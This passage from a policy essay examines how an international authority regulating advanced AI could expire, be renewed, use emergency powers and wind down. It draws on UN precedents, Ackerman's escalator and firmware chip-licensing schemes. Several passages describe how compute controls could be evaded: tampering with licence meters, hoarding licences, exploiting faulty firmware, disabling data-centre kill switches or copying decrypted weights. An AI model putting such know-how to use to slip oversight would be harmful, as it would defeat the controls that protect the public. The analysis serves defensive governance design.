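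The calculation also doesn't allow for time. It counts a lapse as the loss of the authority's entire value, but members might restore the authority. If a typical lapse destroyed only a third of the value, the break-even point in the second row would fall back to H = V. In a close race, though, a five-week lapse might destroy nearly all of it. The table also covers only one decision. A good authority with a 70 per cent chance of renewal at each vote would have only a 17 per cent chance of surviving five votes.

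Halting the development of advanced AI should become less valuable if researchers learn to build it safely. The limits would then mainly deprive people of useful technology, and keeping the authority in place would do harm. An end date is therefore easier to defend if it falls in an authority's later years than in its early ones, when the dangers are least understood and rival laboratories are only beginning to slow down.

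### Would a powerful authority stop on its end date?

Most international bodies close when their mandate ends because they depend on their members. The UN began liquidating its mission in Western Sahara the day after its mandate ended. The mission's observers were officers on loan from national armies, its money came from governments, and it had no reason or means to stay.

A mandate holder that controls the resources it needs can stay in power after its mandate ends. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern neighbouring South West Africa, now Namibia. The UN General Assembly terminated the mandate in October 1966, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa was obliged to leave. South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in March 1990, more than 23 years after the termination, because its own army and officials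 ran the territory.

Whether an AI authority would resemble the observers or South Africa depends on what it controls. An authority with only inspectors would be easy to stop, because inspectors need visas and access to buildings, and a government that considered the mandate over could refuse both.

Remote controls on chips complicate the expiry of an AI authority. If the United States and China installed the mutual shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues suggest, the switches would remain after the treaty expired, and each government could still use them against the other, without legal basis, until engineers removed them. If chips had locks that needed regular approval, and the approvals ended with the authority, AI chips across the member states would stop working. Hospitals and banks that relied on them would press for renewal whatever the authority had done. Locks that opened by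 themselves on the end date would free everyone to race at once. The engineers who design the locks would therefore decide what happens by default when the authority expires, and their decision might matter more than the default rule in the treaty.

An authority that owned the most capable AI would be the hardest to stop. Forethought argues that a project with a large enough lead might give power back to other actors, "but that would be the project's choice". The project might not need its members' money, since in Forethought's plan members buy shares and earn a return on them. It could also need far fewer staff than an ordinary organisation, leaving fewer people to refuse an unlawful order. Forethought describes the scenario as speculative, and it is less likely if AI progress is slow or several competitors stay close behind.

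Several groups might be able to make an authority stop:

- **Its members, through money.** Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, a conference of all the parties adopts the agency's budget, so a majority might be able to starve it even if they could not close it. This works for an inspectorate that lives on contributions.
- **Chip suppliers.** An essay in Persuasion points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. A refusal to supply new chips would weaken an authority gradually, because the ones it already has would last for a few years.
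- **Founding governments with physical controls.** Forethought's project has nine suggested founders. Each would have access to switches that can shut down the data centres, and each would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so any four could refuse.

The physical controls are the most direct of these, and Forethought includes them to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could send engineers to disable the switches. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so anyone controlling the machines while it was running might be able to copy it. The controls would work best if the government hesitated or the other founders caught it early.

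If the mandate of an authority run by the United States and China expired, other countries could do little to stop the two governments from continuing to enforce the limits abroad. The two would still have their satellites, inspectors and armed forces, and could act by agreement between themselves without having to justify each use of force to the other members. Expiry would end the smaller states' legal obligations, but also the few procedural protections they had.

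Governments might not even agree that the mandate had ended, just as they still dispute whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. If the renewal vote were contested, the authority could claim that its mandate had been renewed and keep operating with the support of members who agreed.

An end date is therefore easiest to enforce against an inspectorate that members could have denied money or access anyway. It is hardest to enforce against a project that controls the best models, which is the kind of authority that people worried about concentrated power most want to limit. Forethought's draft treaty makes this worse by giving members up to five years after developing AGI to agree on permanent rules. If progress is as fast as Forethought fears, the project could by then decide for itself whether to accept them.

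## Ways to combine expiry, continuation and review in one charter

An AI authority would hold several powers, and its founders could give them different default rules. An inspector who counts chips can do little damage, while an official who can switch them off can do a great deal. H in the inequality is therefore small for counting chips and large for switching them off, so continuation may suit the first power and expiry the second.

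### Different end dates for different powers

Monitoring, including cameras, chip counts, records and incident warnings, is the best candidate for continuation. The powers to refuse training runs, switch off chips, ban research or authorise force could expire unless members renew them. If those powers lapsed, inspectors would still watch the data centres, so each government could see whether its rivals had begun to race. Members could also restore the powers later without searching for every chip again.

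The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea continue, but the mandate of the experts who monitored them has expired.

Officials who had lost their coercive powers might keep coercing people under the name of monitoring, for example by closing a company's data centre for a four-month "inspection". Founders could cap how many days a year inspections may interrupt work. They would also have to protect the register of who owns which chips, since rivals and spies would want it.

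A body whose powers continue by default still needs people and money. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had no end date. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new members, and in December 2019 the body had too few left to hear a case. A holdover rule would prevent this. Officers would stay until member states chose their successors, and last year's budget would apply until member states adopted a new one.

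The limit on training runs could also continue by default, and founders could write a schedule into the charter that lowers it to keep pace with better training methods. On the estimate Scher and colleagues use, dividing the limit by about 1.7 every six months would keep its effect roughly constant. Governments that wanted a looser limit would then have to win a vote. If the estimate behind the schedule was wrong, the limit might start to ban harmless models, so the council would need to check it regularly.

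### A short extension when members deadlock

An automatic extension gives members more time to agree without another vote. When the Council rejected both drafts on Western Sahara with one day left, even a technical rollover would have needed one. If deadlocked members had a 15 per cent chance of settling in any given month, six more months would give them a 62 per cent chance, and a 30 per cent risk of losing the authority would fall to about 11 per cent. The benefit is smaller if one member wants the authority to lapse, because that member can wait for the extension to end.

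Members who like the existing terms can abuse the extension by refusing to negotiate. Spain's constitution automatically extends the previous year's budget if parliament does not pass a new one, and the government ran on its 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025. Intelsat's interim terms, which favoured the American member, similarly lasted three years longer than planned. An AI charter could therefore allow only one extension per term, limit it to six months, and bar the authority from taking on new tasks during that time.

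### Renewal without a single-state veto

Members could also renew the coercive powers by a qualified majority, with no veto for any state. The chemical-weapons inspectorate already decides by a two-thirds majority, and the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required only a simple majority.

Neither example involved a body that depended as heavily on two states as an AI authority would on the United States and China. One compromise would require ten votes on a fifteen-member council, including at least one of those two states' votes. Suppose each has an independent 15 per cent chance of opposing renewal. Leaving aside the other thirteen votes, renewal would fail about 28 per cent of the time if either state could veto it, but about 2 per cent of the time if blocking it required both.

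In reality the two leading AI powers' opinions of the authority would not be independent, since a finding that angers one may please the other. One of them could keep the authority going with its allies and turn it against its rival. The rival could not block the renewal, but it could leave, and an authority that inspects only one of the two powers would not last long. This option therefore helps most when a great power dislikes the authority but does not want to be blamed for leaving.

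Majorities can be self-interested too, as the Human Rights Council's vote on Yemen showed. Founders might bar a state from voting while inspectors have an unresolved case against it. The UN Charter has a similar rule for parties to a dispute, but Security Council members have mostly ignored it.

### Rising majorities for emergency powers

An authority would probably need some powers only in emergencies, such as ordering a stop to all training in several countries at once. Constitutions usually set out who may declare an emergency but give much less detail on how it ends. An article published by Temple University calls this an "exit problem".

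After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each extension of emergency powers harder to win than the last. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator" and summarised it in The American Prospect. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority of both houses could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70, and every later one 80. Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact numbers. He expected presidents to use emergency powers more cautiously if they knew they would soon need their opponents' votes.

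South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. During the Covid-19 pandemic the government instead relied on a disaster law, under which a minister extended the measures month by month for two years. An AI authority could avoid rising majorities in the same way if its ordinary powers were broad enough.

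Ackerman took inspiration from the Roman Republic, whose dictators he described as holding emergency power for six months at most. But according to *Dictator* (2022), a review of a book by the historian Mark Wilson, the six-month rule probably fell out of use early, and some dictators served longer. In practice, the rule was to resign once the task was done. Of the 66 known dictators before the office lapsed, only one tried to stay beyond his mandate. Wilson attributes this partly to their isolation, since they had no army loyal to them personally. Sulla and Caesar, who revived the office in the first century BC, did have such armies, and Caesar remained dictator until his assassination.

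On a fifteen-member council, Ackerman's thresholds would be 8, 9, 11 and 12 votes. If each member had a 0.8 probability of supporting an extension, independently at each vote, the emergency would pass all four votes 53 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if eight votes were always enough. With a probability of 0.6, the figures are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. Rising thresholds would nearly always stop an emergency with lukewarm support, but would also end almost half of the well-supported ones within eight months. They would make no difference in the US–China draft, where both governments must agree from the start.

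Some limits should hold regardless of the size of the majority. In *The Priority of Morality*, a reply to Ackerman, Cole (2004) objected to letting the government detain people without evidence, however many legislators approved. The equivalent for an AI authority might be a ban on punishing researchers for what they have published, which no emergency vote could lift. Rigid time limits, however, can be dangerous. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and a single extension of 60, and Ackerman thought officials would be tempted to break the law if the danger outlasted these limits.

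### A review before the vote, and an early way out

An independent review helps only if members receive it in time to use it. An AI charter could require a report six months before the coercive powers expire and a vote three months before, which leaves three months to prepare for a lapse.

The authority's supporters would try to choose sympathetic reviewers. To prevent the same problem in legislative committees overseeing an emergency, Ackerman proposed giving the opposition most of the seats and letting it nominate three candidates for chair, from whom the majority would pick the one it objected to least. For an AI authority, governments without a council seat could nominate the reviewers and the council could choose among them. The reviewers would also need the right to see the authority's files. If the authority withheld files, it could lose its right to the automatic extension.

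The same panel could operate a trigger termination, under which the coercive powers would end sixty days after five of seven reviewers found a serious abuse and six council members agreed. Six members could block a renewal anyway, so the trigger would in effect bring the renewal vote forward. Letting the panel decide whether the standard has been met leaves less room for disputes like the one that followed the snapback against Iran, though governments would then put pressure on the reviewers.

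### Chip licences that lapse

Members could also build expiry into the chips themselves. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how a licence that runs out could work:

1. A regulator writes a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. It signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
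2. The chip checks that the file is meant for it, that the signature is genuine, and that the number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. It records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it has a new licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, it would last about a week. Owners could email in their chips' identity numbers, so the chips would not need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a pause button, because an international body could stop large-scale AI development by refusing to issue new licences.

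Petrie suggests that chips could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them, mainly so that one stolen key could not be used to forge a licence. The same rule would also divide political control. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could stop every chip in the system. If any two of three signatures were enough, with the third held by a panel of other members, neither country could stop the chips or keep them running on its own. But each licence applies to one chip, so two signatories could still refuse licences to a third country while approving them for their own chips.

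Petrie estimated in 2024 that a prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips could receive it as a software update if they had certain common security features. The H100 appears to have them. The design has several weaknesses:

- Someone with the right equipment could tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism, though doing this to thousands of chips would be hard.
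- The chip's secure memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences.
- Owners could save up licences and keep working for some time after the regulators stopped signing.
- One faulty version of the chip's official software could let owners avoid the check on every chip that still ran it.

Sturdier designs need new hardware. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each of which blocks an essential operation unless it has recently received authorisation. He makes stopping the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical", and quotes Petrie's warning that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones.

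So far, governments and companies have got only as far as tracking chips. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The US Senate is considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, to its annual defence bill. The industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him they could do it. The act would not disable any chip. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a valid licence before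 they start work, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The licence would be American, and other governments would have no part in signing it.

For the next few years, the simplest way to stop a data centre is to cut its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could verify this from outside by measuring how much electricity the site draws. It also warns that cutting the power would harm any other important computing at the site, so AI chips should be housed in separate buildings.

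If chips carried licences, the founders would need a fallback for the end of the mandate that neither stops every chip nor unlocks them all. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a full-chip "kill switch" too drastic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative to shutdown, in which chips run at reduced capacity once a licence expires. National regulators could then license ordinary work while large training runs stayed slow. Engineers would have to install the fallback before the mandate ended, because afterwards there might be nobody with the authority to change it.

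Chips with more flexible rules would make such changes easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a security system that would let developers prove what they are using their chips for. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers could set the system to accept only rule changes that the appropriate parties had approved, so members could make rule changes depend on a vote.

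### How long the terms should last when AI moves fast

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how much time horizons would grow at each rate.

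| Doubling time | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | about 640-fold |
| Four months | 8-fold | 64-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 295-fold | about 1.5 million-fold |

The last column is not a forecast. The rates differ so widely that a term suited to one could be badly wrong for another. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its figures may lag behind new releases or skip some of them. A model's danger also does not rise in proportion to its time horizon.

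If a review takes three months and must be ready six months before expiry, a one-year term leaves only 3 months of work to judge, compared with 15 in a two-year term and 51 in a five-year term. Companies would also spend most of a one-year term preparing for a lapse. These drawbacks weigh against very short terms, which otherwise seem attractive because even the slowest rate would make a body with fixed technical rules obsolete within a few years.

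Members can avoid most of this conflict by updating the technical rules much more often than they renew the powers. The council could revise the training limit twice a year, or sooner if a new method appeared, without putting the authority's existence to a vote. The term of the coercive powers would then depend on how soon members need to judge again how officials use them. Three to five years seems reasonable. The first term should be the longest, since an early lapse would be the most dangerous.

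Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal in the US Congress has a much longer interval. AI companies would need a federal charter and would have to seek reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). At a doubling time of four months, that is 30 doublings. Executives would also certify their companies' safety every quarter.

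### Closing an authority without losing control of what it holds

A monitoring body can leave much unfinished business when it closes, as the UN's last weapons inspectorate for Iraq did. The Security Council closed it in June 2007, more than four years after its inspectors had left Iraq. A month later, its spokesman told Arms Control Today that the inspectorate still had missile engines, artillery shells and bombs, and that the UN had yet to decide how open to make its archives. Most of the documents contained some information that could help a weapons programme. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* lists other unsettled matters, including staff, property and intelligence that governments had supplied in confidence. Russia abstained on the closure because the resolution did not provide for information on whether Iraq had banned weapons in March 2003.

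The inspectors had a workable rule for publishing their history of Iraq's programmes. The head of the inspectorate told the UN Security Council that they had removed technical information that could help someone make weapons, and the names of foreign companies, banks, countries and individuals. An AI authority could apply the same two tests to its records. It should also have to publish a final report on every unresolved case, so that a government could not suppress an investigation by closing the body.

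An AI model's weights are harder to deal with than chips or paper files, which have a known location, because anyone who has held the weights may have kept a copy. The safest policy is to collect as few weights as possible and leave them on sealed machines at the developer's site. If the authority has confiscated a forbidden model, returning it at closure would give the owner access just as enforcement ends. Destroying it is the better default, although this helps only if no other copies exist. Governments whose scientists want to study the model will object, so the founders need to settle the matter before the authority holds anything valuable.

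Confiscated chips could go back to their owners in stages over a year, so that no company gains a sudden head start. Inspectors will know the layout and weaknesses of data centres in many countries, so the authority could pay them not to work for a developer for a year after they leave. It should collect the money for this in advance. The UN's cash shortage in 2026 shows what can happen if a body has to ask for money after its members have lost interest.

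Officials can also use a wind-down to stay in office. The charter could let them count, seal, return or destroy what the body holds during the wind-down year, but forbid them to open new cases.

### One charter in three situations

The following example combines these options for an authority whose fifteen-member council includes the United States and China. The thresholds and terms are illustrative.

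| Power | Term | Votes needed | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips, run cameras, keep records | No end date | 12 to end it | It continues, with the same officers and budget |
| Limit training runs | No end date, with a falling limit | 10 to change the schedule | The limit keeps falling on schedule |
| Refuse training runs, withhold chip licences | Five years, then three at a time | 10 to renew, including the United States or China | One six-month extension, then it lapses |
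| Issue emergency orders against named sites | Two weeks, then two months at a time | 8, then 9, 11 and 12 | The order lapses |

Suppose the authority has behaved well, and eight months before its coercive powers expire, its inspectors catch one of the two great powers hiding a large training run. The accused government votes against renewal. If four allies join it, the vote is 10 to 5 and the powers continue. If five do, the vote is 9 to 6 and the six-month extension begins. Both sides will then try to win one more vote, and a small state on the council could demand major concessions for its support. If no member changes its vote during the extension, the authority loses the power to refuse training runs, but its cameras stay in place and it can still report breaches of the limit. The accused government could also withdraw altogether, and no voting rule prevents that.

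Now suppose that the authority has been approving a friendly company's training runs while delaying those of the company's competitors. The review panel reports this six months before expiry, and six council members use the trigger, so the coercive powers end sixty days later with no automatic extension. The scheme fails if the authority has won over ten governments by promising their companies quick approval, because they would renew the powers despite the public report. The monitoring power also has no end date, and four loyal members could keep it in force, so a widely distrusted authority could go on running cameras in everyone's data centres. Founders who fear this more than an accidental lapse could let ten votes end the monitoring once the panel has found an abuse.

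The third situation is an emergency. Members have failed to renew the coercive powers, and the six-month extension has four weeks left when thieves steal the weights of a dangerous model and begin training it further in two data centres. The head of the authority orders both sites to stop for two weeks, and eight members extend the order for two months, past the date when the ordinary powers lapse. The order covers only those two sites, and it ends after about six and a half months unless twelve members support it by then.

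Officials who are about to lose their powers have a reason to claim there is an emergency. Ackerman would have allowed a state of emergency only after an attack, because security services can always point to some looming danger. For AI, that could be too late. The charter could instead require an event that inspectors can confirm, such as stolen weights or a training run above the limit, and rule out emergencies based on a forecast alone. That would stop many false alarms, but it would also prevent the authority from acting on a well-founded warning about a model that had not yet done anything wrong. Founders who think such a model could be catastrophic may not accept that.
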